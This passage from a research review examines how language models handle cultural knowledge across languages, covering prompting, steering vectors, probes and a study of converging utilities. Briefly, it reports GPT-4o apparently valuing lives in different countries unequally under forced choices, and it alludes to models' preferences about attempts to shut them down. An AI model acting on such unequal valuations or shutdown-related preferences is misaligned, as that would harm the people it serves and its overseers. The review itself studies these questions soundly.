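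Translation could explain part of the result. The general questions were first written in English and the local ones in the local language, so KnowledgeGap includes any benefit from seeing a question in its original wording. Native speakers checked the translations of the local questions, but this wouldn't help if a model saw the original exam in training. Larger models tend to memorize more, which could also account for some of the growth with size. Testing the models on questions about Greece first written in English would help rule this out.

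Prompting in the local language also can't help a model recall something it never learned. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) used open-ended questions and found that most models already lacked the cultural knowledge when asked in English. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed more of it when asked in Igbo, while five other models wrote noticeably worse in Igbo than in English.

### How both results can hold

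In an invented example, a small and a large model answer general questions and questions about one country, and all the questions within a set are equally difficult. The table shows the share they get right:

| Model | General, English | General, local language | Local, English | Local, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Large | 85% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Under the item-response formula, θ − *b* is the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)). Difficulty cancels when comparing two languages on the same questions, so the small model's GlobalGap is ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.60/0.40), or −0.81. The other gaps follow in the same way:

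| Model | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.81 | −0.20 | 0.61 |
| Large | −0.35 | +0.44 | 0.79 |

As models grow, the difference between the two languages on general questions shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. On local questions, the local language goes from a 5-point disadvantage to a 10-point advantage. If a researcher used only one type of question, whether language would seem to matter less or more with scale would depend on which type they chose.

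However, the gap in accuracy between two languages doesn't measure how often a model's answers differ between them. The small model's accuracy on local questions is nearly equal in the two languages, but it might be getting completely different questions right in each. Zhang and colleagues show that language can affect accuracy more in larger models, but this doesn't prove that those models' answers agree less often across languages.

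The clearest reason for answers to differ across languages is that the right answer depends on where the user lives, as with the number to call for an ambulance. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) distinguishes general facts from questions about a culture or place. A model that improved at both would give more uniform answers about general facts and more varied answers to the cultural or local questions.

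Strong models can express nearly the same political opinions in different languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on political proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh, Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. These questions have no correct answer, so accuracy can't explain the agreement. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) likewise found few significant differences between the values that models expressed in English and Chinese, and suggests that the models may have a common profile in both languages. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

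### Changing the language versus naming the country

Language may still be useful for steering a model toward national opinion. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked eight models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions. They compared English prompts with prompts in the language of each of ten countries. Switching to the local language improved the match with national opinion in more than 82% of 240 comparisons.

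They conclude that language steers models more effectively than existing methods, but most of those comparisons added the local language to a prompt that already named the country. The table separates the two, using the similarity score from Santurkar and colleagues' study (1 is a perfect match), averaged over the eight models:

| Country | English, no country | Local language, no country | English, country named | Local language, country named |
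|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| Germany | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Japan | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| Vietnam | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| South Korea | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.864 |
| Uruguay | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.868 | 0.873 |

Prompting in the local language worked about as well as naming the country, and doing both worked better than either alone. Vietnamese was especially effective, which gives some support from outside Europe to Rystrøm and colleagues' idea about languages spoken mainly in one country. Prompting in Spanish had almost no effect for Uruguay, probably because 12 countries in the survey use it.

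Liu, Kaneko and Chu also tested the Qwen2.5 family in six sizes. The next table shows how much the score changed when the prompt switched from English to the local language, with no country named:

| Country | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −0.013 | −0.014 | +0.011 | +0.021 | +0.027 | +0.017 |
| Germany | −0.003 | −0.006 | +0.036 | −0.021 | −0.013 | +0.027 |

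Switching the prompt language to Chinese or German hurt the two smallest models and helped the largest one. Among the models in between, the benefit grew fairly steadily with size for Chinese but was erratic for German. This is decent evidence that a model needs some minimum ability in a language before prompting in it can steer the model, and weaker evidence that the benefit keeps growing after that.

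Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found instead that, on 63 survey questions, asking the model to take a cultural perspective helped more than changing the language. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Their models had to choose one answer, while those in Liu, Kaneko and Chu's study gave percentages, which may explain part of the difference. The results of Wedgwood and colleagues also suggest that prompting in the local language leaves much room for improvement. Their baseline prompts were already in that language, so the 21% improvement from asking GPT-5.4 to predict a country's answers was in addition to any effect of language.

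In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) found that using the local language usually helped even when the prompt named the country. They tested eight models on populations from 27 countries where people mainly speak Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English. When asked whether freedom or security matters more, about 90% of Jordanians chose security. Prompted in English to answer as Jordanians, Qwen2.5-72B put 100% of its probability on freedom. Prompted in Arabic, it put 79.2% on security.

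That case is unusually dramatic, and some models got worse in the local language, including the Llama 3 models in Arabic. Size seemed to affect how evenly the gains were spread. The largest Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models improved by similar amounts across the language groups, while the smaller versions improved mainly for some of them. But two models from other families also had balanced gains, with only 7 and 9 billion parameters.

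Even the direction of the effect can depend on the model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English with prompts in the user's own language, naming the same country in both. Prompting in the user's own language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist.

### Should the answer change with the language?

Researchers disagree about whether any of this variation is desirable. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) consider it a fault when the user has stated a nationality. In their example, a British user asks a question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish, so the language of the prompt overrides the user's stated nationality.

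One study measured how consistently models answered everyday questions across eight languages, using a score for agreement beyond chance that counts invalid answers as disagreement. With no nationality given, the score was 0.31 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.58 for Gemma 2 27B. The larger models were more consistent, but each model comes from a different family, so size may not explain the difference. Stating a nationality raised the average scores only slightly, to 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62.

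To make models more consistent, Resck and colleagues asked each model the same question in all eight languages, found its most common answer, and used preference optimization to train it toward that answer in every language. This raised the scores by 0.07 to 0.10. The training had only small effects on Qwen's and Gemma's cultural knowledge and on how well their answers fit a stated nationality. Llama lost more, with its accuracy on cultural questions about the eight countries in the training data falling from 69.8% to 62.0%, although a softer version of the training recovered most of the loss.

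Resck and colleagues limit their argument to users who state a nationality. They accept that models should often adapt to the language when users don't state one, and warn that others could use their training method to suppress legitimate cultural differences. But their training questions named no country or nationality, and the trained models also became more consistent across languages when users stated no nationality. A Persian speaker who doesn't say where they live would therefore be more likely to get the answer the model gives in most other languages. Training only on prompts that state a nationality would fit the argument better.

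Medicine is a harder case because an inconsistent answer could hurt someone. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* describes one line of research that treats any difference between a model's answers in two languages as an error, and another that adapts answers to the patient's language and culture. Studies in the first line often translate English answers and use them as the standard for every other language. A model can then lose points in Hindi for advice that suits a patient in India better than the English answer.

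Consistency alone also doesn't show that a model's answers reflect what users say about themselves. Resck and colleagues point out that a model could give a Mexican user the typical American answer in all eight languages and still score perfectly on consistency.

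## How much models know about cultures and how much of it they use

Prompting in the local language often moves a model only part of the way toward local answers. The model may not have learned the local facts, or it may have learned them but not use them. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give an example of the second case. GPT-4o answers orange when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answers green, the usual color there. More training text could supply missing facts, but a better prompt may be enough when the model has already learned them.

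### The explicit–implicit localization gap

To measure unused knowledge, Veselovsky and colleagues wrote two-option questions about the United States, Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. Some ask which of two names the user probably has, or which of two cities the user probably lives in. Others cover food, drinks, traditions and laws. Usually one option is American and the other is local. The researchers then compared two prompts:

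gap = accuracy(English, "I live in Turkey") − accuracy(Turkish, no country)

The gap was above 10 percentage points for most combinations of model and country. It reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model built for many languages.

Larger models had smaller gaps. The average was 35 points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for Gemma 2 27B, and it fell from 37 to 20 between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The paper's accuracy figures imply slightly smaller gaps, but they show where the improvement came from:

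| Model | Country stated | Language stated | Neither stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1% | 83.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.8% | 88.1% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.8% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% | 87.2% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 89.2% | 88.5% | 77.6% |

The larger models did better than the smaller ones only when they had to work out which country mattered, not when the country was stated. The questions are easy, so both sizes may be close to the maximum score, and the test may not reveal a difference in how much they know about culture.

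The middle column shows results for prompts that include a sentence such as "I am currently speaking Turkish". This raised the small Llama's accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 34 for stating the country, but for the large Llama it worked almost as well as stating the country. The large model could apparently infer the country from the language, while the small one mostly couldn't. But Gemma could already do this fairly well at 9 billion parameters, so the ability doesn't depend on size alone.

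Even a one-word clue to the culture, such as "baklava" or "lira" placed before the question, reduced the average gap from 37 to about 15 points for the small Llama and from 20 to about 11 for the large one.

Some of the gap comes from reasonable behavior. An English speaker could live almost anywhere, and all the models did poorly on American questions when the prompt didn't mention the United States. Without those questions, Llama's gap falls from 36 points to 14 as model size increases, a larger improvement than when they are included. GPT-4o also declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt gave no cultural context. These refusals lower its accuracy, even though it is reasonable not to guess where someone lives.

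### Naming the country makes answers more alike

Stating the country has a cost in open-ended writing. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story or a local recipe, and collected 30 responses to each. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, with and without a country in the prompt:

| Model | No country | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
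| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

Similarity rose in every model. The rise was slightly smaller in the larger Gemma and Llama models, but the difference between sizes is within the margin of error. Some increase is unavoidable, since thirty stories set in Turkey share at least their setting. More worryingly, GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated responses as more stereotypical when a country was stated.

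### Steering a model from the inside

Researchers can also make a model use its cultural knowledge without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that stated a country and led to local answers. They then subtracted the average from prompts that stated no country and led to non-local answers. The difference is a steering vector *v*, which they added to the model's activations *h* as it wrote:

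h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. Veselovsky and colleagues ran these experiments on Gemma 2 9B.

A vector calculated from English prompts also produced more local answers in other languages. A vector calculated only from questions about names worked on other subjects too, raising the share of local answers from 47% to 90% on questions about cities and from 48% to 62% on questions about food, traditions and laws. Stating the country still worked better, raising those shares to 100% and 84%.

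Because one option was usually American, a vector might have only pushed the model away from American answers. The researchers checked this with questions that had five options, each from a different country. A country's own vector raised accuracy from 42% to 72% for Bangladesh, but only from 23% to 31% for France. Stating the country gave 86% in both cases. So the vectors carry some information about particular countries, but the one for France carries very little.

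Steering reduced the variety of responses much less than stating the country did. Across five languages, the average similarity between responses was about 0.33 by default, 0.34 with steering and 0.37 with the country stated. But steering lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on a broad knowledge exam and by 8 to 11 points on a test of common misconceptions.

The steered answers also sometimes missed the intended country. With the Turkish vector, the model described a dip from Syria and a dance from the Levant. With the Bangladeshi vector, it described a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These are only a few published examples, but they suggest that some vectors represent a region more than a country.

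Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a more selective method for 22 countries in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, some of which people can interpret, such as references to tea. They found the features that best distinguished the countries and strengthened the ones typical of the target country. Two language models then compared pairs of responses on how faithfully they reflected the culture and how rare their cultural details were.

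Steering added to the effect of prompting. When the prompt named the country, Gemma 2 9B's steered responses won 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity. Steering without naming the country also beat naming it without steering, by 48% to 24% on faithfulness. The benefit was weaker in Gemma 2 2B, where steering won 37% of the rarity comparisons and lost 29%.

Steering adds no facts, so any true details it brings out must already have been in the model. If larger models gain more from steering, they may hold more knowledge that ordinary prompts don't reach. But the largest model tested had only 9 billion parameters, and the judges might have mistaken invented details for rare ones. The researchers also chose each country's steering strength so that steered responses outscored responses to ordinary country prompts. If they used the same writing prompts for the final comparison,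 that would favor steering.

Steering didn't work equally well everywhere. For Egypt, steering alone won 5 comparisons with ordinary country prompts and lost 11. Combined with a prompt that named Egypt, it won 13 and lost 5. Apparently, the features could enrich a response about Egypt but couldn't reliably make the model write about Egypt without the prompt.

Models of similar size can also differ a lot in how easily researchers can steer them. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Some moved easily and others were hard to move. Pushing a model along one axis also shifted it along the other, similar to how the two sets of values are correlated among real people. This makes it hard to match a country with an unusual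 combination of values.

### Eighteen models and ten mythologies

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested whether 18 open models have knowledge of mythology that they don't use. They chose 27 roles, such as the sun god or the bringer of fire, and listed who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Egyptian.

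A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, tested whether those activations contain information about a figure's culture. The model was given a sentence with the figure's name and role but not the culture, and the probe predicted which of the ten cultures the figure came from. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names was right 60% of the time, since Finnish and Japanese names, for example, look quite different. The probe averaged 79% using the best layer in each model.

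The researchers also asked the models directly, for example, for the name of the sun god in Finnish mythology. The models averaged only 26%. When they could choose from the ten figures who fill the same role in different traditions, they averaged 67%. The table shows results for four model families:

| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Free answer | Probe minus free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
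| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

In every family, the gap between probe and output shrank as models got larger but never disappeared. The paper also gives a gap of 0.33 for the largest Gemma. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent cultural differences well but lose them when turning activations into words.

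That conclusion is too strong, because the probe identifies a culture from a name, while a free answer requires the model to produce a name from a culture and a role. Plenty of people would recognize Amaterasu as Japanese without being able to name the Japanese sun goddess. A model can also know more than the probe detects, since the largest Gemma scored 0.95 on multiple choice but only 0.69 on the probe.

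Comparing multiple choice with free answers is fairer, because both start with the culture and the role. By this measure, the gap grew with model size, from 0.32 to 0.55 in Phi-4, from 0.29 to 0.57 in Yi and from 0.14 to 0.52 in Gemma. It also grew between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The smallest Llama rarely answered with a letter, so its multiple-choice score means little. Larger models recalled more names than smaller ones, but they improved much more at recognizing the right name.

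Inconsistencies in the answer key may explain some of the low scores for free answers. The published dataset describes one role as the "Thunder-god's weapon", but lists Zeus as the Greek answer and Vajra, which is a weapon, as the Indian one. Elsewhere the paper calls the same role the supreme sky god and gives Thor as the Norse answer, while acknowledging that the chief Norse sky god is Odin.

The wrong answers don't clearly support the idea that models replace less famous names with famous ones either. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its wrong answers started with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which looks more like guessing. On multiple-choice questions about the Roman tradition, models chose the Greek counterpart in about half of their errors, but the dataset lists Apollo, Prometheus and Deucalion for both traditions, so some of those may not be real errors.

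### What a probe can prove

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can read some information from a model's activations. It doesn't show that the model uses that information to answer, or that it could put it into words. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the model may store it in a form the probe can't read.

To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its answers change. Chelombitko and colleagues swapped activations between prompts about different cultures. At the most sensitive layer, which was usually in the last quarter of the network, the swap made a typical model prefer the other culture's name 75% of the time. However, activations so close to the output nearly determine the next word, so swapping them would change the answer no matter where the model stored the knowledge.

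Suppressing neurons is a better test of whether a model relies on them. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, 2026) reports that suppressing certain neurons lowered performance on cultural tests by up to 30% and left general language understanding mostly intact. This is good evidence that models rely on those neurons for cultural questions. *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu) found cultural features that stayed the same when the wording or format of a task changed, so they are less likely to respond only to particular words.

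### Knowing facts and knowing how cultures relate

A model could know the national dish of every country without knowing which cuisines are similar. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argues that tests should measure awareness of how cultures vary, as well as knowledge of cultural facts. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes such a test and applies it to eight models, covering 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency.

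MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) asked a model the same question about every country and recorded the probability it gave each possible answer. It then calculated how similar each pair of countries was and put the results in a table, or matrix. Effective rank counts the distinct patterns in the matrix, and the spectral gap ratio measures how far the countries share a single pattern.

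Both numbers come from the matrix's eigenvalues, which show how much of the overall pattern each independent grouping of countries accounts for. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₂ the next largest and *pᵢ* each eigenvalue's share of the total, common definitions are

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

spectral gap ratio = λ₁ / λ₂

In an invented example, four countries can be related in four ways. Similarity runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical answers.

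| Pattern | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four give the same answers | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | infinite |
| No two countries overlap | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Two pairs, identical within each pair | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 |

House numbers resemble the top row because they look much the same everywhere. Currency resembles the next row, since most countries have their own. Religion resembles the two pairs, with a few large faiths that divide countries into blocs. The researchers expect food to resemble the last row, with many local dishes but plenty of common ingredients and staples. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a rule from anthropology that treats a gap ratio above 3 as a sign of one shared culture. By that rule, the four countries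 in the last row share a food culture despite their local differences.

All eight models, large and small, grouped food with currency, as if countries' cuisines had almost nothing in common. Llama 8B had the best overall score, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter version, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models scored about the same as each other. GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, treated countries as alike in every domain. The researchers suggest that instruction-tuned models stop improving on this test at around 2 billion parameters.

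The human comparison only partly supports the criticism about food. The researchers asked 80 people from 16 world regions to rank the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. People ranked convenience foods near the bottom but national dishes near the top, along with currency. The models' answers about national dishes may therefore be closer to ordinary opinion than the criticism suggests.

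The answer format might also hide what models know about food. If the possible answers are names of dishes, the answers for two countries that have nearly the same stew under different names would not overlap. Comparing ingredients would show whether the models really miss the connection.

Other evidence suggests that models do represent some of these regional links. Khanuja and colleagues found a feature for olives and olive oil shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) asked models to adapt mathematics problems to different cultures and found that the models' changes clustered by region, with Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi close together. But the models also mixed up neighboring countries. When the prompt specified Bengali-speaking students in India, the models used Bangladesh's currency in 76% of cases involving money.

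Food may still be a weakness. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) compared recipes from a dish's country of origin with versions adapted to other cultures and found that models' internal layers only weakly distinguished the two.

The test of cultural structure seems to have some practical value. In 1,200 conversations, six models recommended recipes to a simulated user modeled on the breakfast habits of real volunteers. The Llama models, which had done well on the structural test, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes than Gemma. Because so few model families were tested, some other difference between Llama and Gemma could explain this result. The volunteers who reviewed a sample of the conversations also found the recipes repetitive.

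### Does size add facts, structure or readiness?

Larger models hold more facts, at least about less familiar subjects. In the mythology test, multiple-choice scores roughly doubled from the smallest to the largest Yi and Gemma models. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) also supports this. It collected cultural knowledge from language models and gave it to smaller ones, which then did better at cultural reasoning and storytelling. The improvement suggests that the smaller models didn't already know some of these facts or couldn't use them.

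Larger models are also more likely to use what they know about a country when they have to work out which country a question is about. The best evidence is Veselovsky and colleagues' comparison of models within two families, where nearly all the improvement with size came on prompts that didn't state the country. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (2025) found something similar when it added cultural information to prompts, which helped 14-billion-parameter Qwen models more than smaller models. Using knowledge is harder when a model must recall an uncommon name without a list of options, and larger models have improved much less at this than at recognizing the name.

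There is little sign that models capture how cultures relate any better as they grow beyond a few billion parameters. The evidence is limited, coming mainly from one study of eight models, all tested in English and none above 70 billion parameters. Larger models might even hide some differences within countries. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) found that larger models' answers showed stronger consensus in countries with more than one culture, though its groups of large and small models came from a mix of families.

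For cultures with little text online, models' lack of knowledge is probably a bigger problem than their failure to use what they know. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less likely to confuse such cultures with dominant ones, probably because the models knew so little about them. Models need more training data about these cultures, or a source to consult when answering.

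## Convergence of stated preferences among larger models

Knowing many cultures well doesn't determine which outcomes a model prefers when the prompt names no culture. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the most direct claim that these default preferences become more alike as models grow. They showed 23 chat models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or the gift of a kayak, and had them choose one by answering only "A" or "B".

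### From forced choices to utilities

A utility is a number for how strongly a model favors an outcome. To estimate it, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times in each order, because models sometimes favor an option for its position. Testing all 124,750 possible pairs would have been expensive, so they used 8,965, concentrating on close calls. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

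P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. Software adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible.

The researchers checked the fit on pairs they had left out. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy tended to rise with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (correlation 0.76). Circular preferences, such as *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, fell below 1% in the largest models.

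### Three outcomes and two models

In an invented example, two models have these utilities, which average zero for each model:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The model receives $5,000 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The model receives a coffee mug | −1.2 | −1.2 |

If every variance is 0.5, Model A chooses lower poverty over the money with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%. Model B chooses the money 79% of the time. Their cosine similarity is

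cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²) = 1.84 / 2.48 = 0.74

A similarity of 1 means that the two sets of utilities are proportional, and −1 means that they are exactly opposed. These models make opposite choices in the only hard comparison but still score 0.74, because both give the mug a far lower utility than the other two options. Removing the mug and shifting the other two utilities to average zero again would give a similarity of −1. A list with many easy comparisons can therefore make models look alike even if they differ on the contested ones. The real list has many easy comparisons because it ranges from a devastating asteroid impact to a gift of $10.

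The second measure, spread, is the standard deviation of the models' utilities for each outcome, averaged over outcomes. Here the standard deviation is 0.4 for lower poverty, 0.4 for the money and 0 for the mug, so the spread is 0.27.

### Similarity rises and spread falls

Mazeika and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the utilities of each pair of models in a set of 21, which they ordered by MMLU score from Qwen2.5 0.5B to GPT-4o. More capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families. To measure the spread in utilities, they grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score. Spread fell as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98, but this figure exaggerates the trend's regularity because neighboring groups share most of their members.

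The models' preferences over 150 American policy proposals also clustered tightly, on the left of the political range. This part of the study is closer to cultural values than the parts about gifts and disasters, but it covers only one country's politics.

### Shared data and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models converge because developers train them on overlapping text. They compare this convergence with evidence that models' internal representations (their activations) also become more alike with scale. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that different neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their hypothesis concerns representations, not preferences.

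Huh and colleagues compare two networks by finding the inputs that each one places closest to a given input and measuring how much the two sets overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also represented captions more similarly to how vision models represented the matching images. One proposed cause is that each additional task rules out some ways of representing the world. Another is that larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation.

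Later work has narrowed this claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by scrambling the data to measure the score expected by chance. Most of the convergence in global structure then disappeared, but models still increasingly agreed about which inputs are close neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this contrast is hard to interpret because the global and local measures differ in more than scale.

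Even the original hypothesis would only weakly support convergence in values, because similar representations don't guarantee similar opinions, and reality constrains facts much more than preferences. Networks trained on entirely different data might still converge on the same facts, but Mazeika and colleagues' explanation for shared preferences depends on overlapping training data.

However, shared beliefs could produce similar utilities without similar values. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to the news of a cure. If larger models have more accurate beliefs about the present, they will agree more about such outcomes. The researchers report that this distorts results little in practice, but consider it a concern for the convergence result in particular.

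### Is size the cause?

The trend is measured against MMLU scores, which are only loosely related to size. Llama 2 13B scores lower than Qwen2.5 1.5B despite having almost nine times as many parameters. A better test of size would compare Qwen2.5 with Gemma 2 at about 2 billion parameters and again at about 30 billion, to see whether their stated preferences are more similar at the larger size.

Post-training may also cause the convergence. All the models the paper lists are chat models, which developers tune toward similar ideas of helpful and harmless behavior. This tuning may directly address some of the outcomes, such as stopping an attempt to shut the model down. More capable models may have learned the tuning better. Repeating the test on base models of several sizes would help separate the effect of post-training from that of shared text.

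### Noise makes small models look different

I think measurement noise is the most serious problem for the claim about scale. As in Rystrøm and colleagues' imagined surveys, random variation in a small model's answers lowers its similarity to anything else. The standard formula for this effect is approximately

observed similarity = true similarity × √(r_A × r_B)

Here *r* is a model's reliability, the correlation between its utilities from two independent rounds of questions. Suppose two small models have identical underlying preferences, each with a reliability of 0.4. Their observed similarity would be only 0.4. Two large models with those same preferences and a reliability of 0.95 would score 0.95. The models would seem to converge with size even though their underlying preferences were identical at both sizes.

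The noise explanation is plausible because Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities predict small models' choices less well. The falling spread doesn't rule it out, since noise can also scatter small models' utilities. Asking small models many more questions, or dividing each similarity by √(r_A × r_B), would show how much of the trend remains. Noise would weaken the claim that smaller models had different values, but not the finding that strong models agree with each other, because strong models' utilities fit well.

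### A neutral option changes the answer

Khan and colleagues retested the paper's result that GPT-4o places different values on lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favored some of the 11 countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They conclude that the apparent ranking depends heavily on forcing the model to choose.

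Mazeika and colleagues partly address this in their paper, arguing that models can express indifference in a forced choice by always picking the same letter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50/50 preference, which also improved the fit of the utilities. They found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when they rephrased the questions, relabeled the options or translated the questions into any of six other languages.

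These results are compatible if GPT-4o has learned to say that all lives are equal but still leans one way when that answer isn't available. The importance of that leaning depends on how the model behaves outside the test. In open-ended questions, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which fitted utilities to seven newer models with an average accuracy of 94.4%, reports a gap between utilities and behavior. Khan and colleagues' retest covered only one model and one subject, so it weakens the claim about countries more than the claim that models converge.

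### Context and newer models

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the effect of more realistic changes in context. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The relative value of two outcomes also typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between the most and least favorable contexts.

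Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger model, had significant changes in 33% of comparisons, against 12% for Llama 3.1 8B. Outcomes moved about as far in both models' rankings, by an average of 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama, so Claude's shifts may have been easier to detect because its answers were steadier. Claude's relative values did change more, by a typical factor of 3.7 compared with 1.7 for Llama.

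Models agree less about the ranking of countries than about the broad ranking of outcomes. When asked which countries have a more interesting culture or cooler people, Claude, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3 leaned toward the Global South, whereas an earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini found the opposite. Despite these different defaults, all five models responded to context in the same direction, shifting toward the Global South when writing a video script and toward the Global North when given no task.

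None of these comparisons includes people, most of whom would also prefer a cure for Alzheimer's to a nuclear war. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten frontier models with 47 people on a values questionnaire. The models gave very similar answers, while the people varied much more. The models' average answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the human average, so the models were alike partly because they all resembled a typical participant. Their questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with their choices in practical scenarios, at 0.32 on average, though the figure for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

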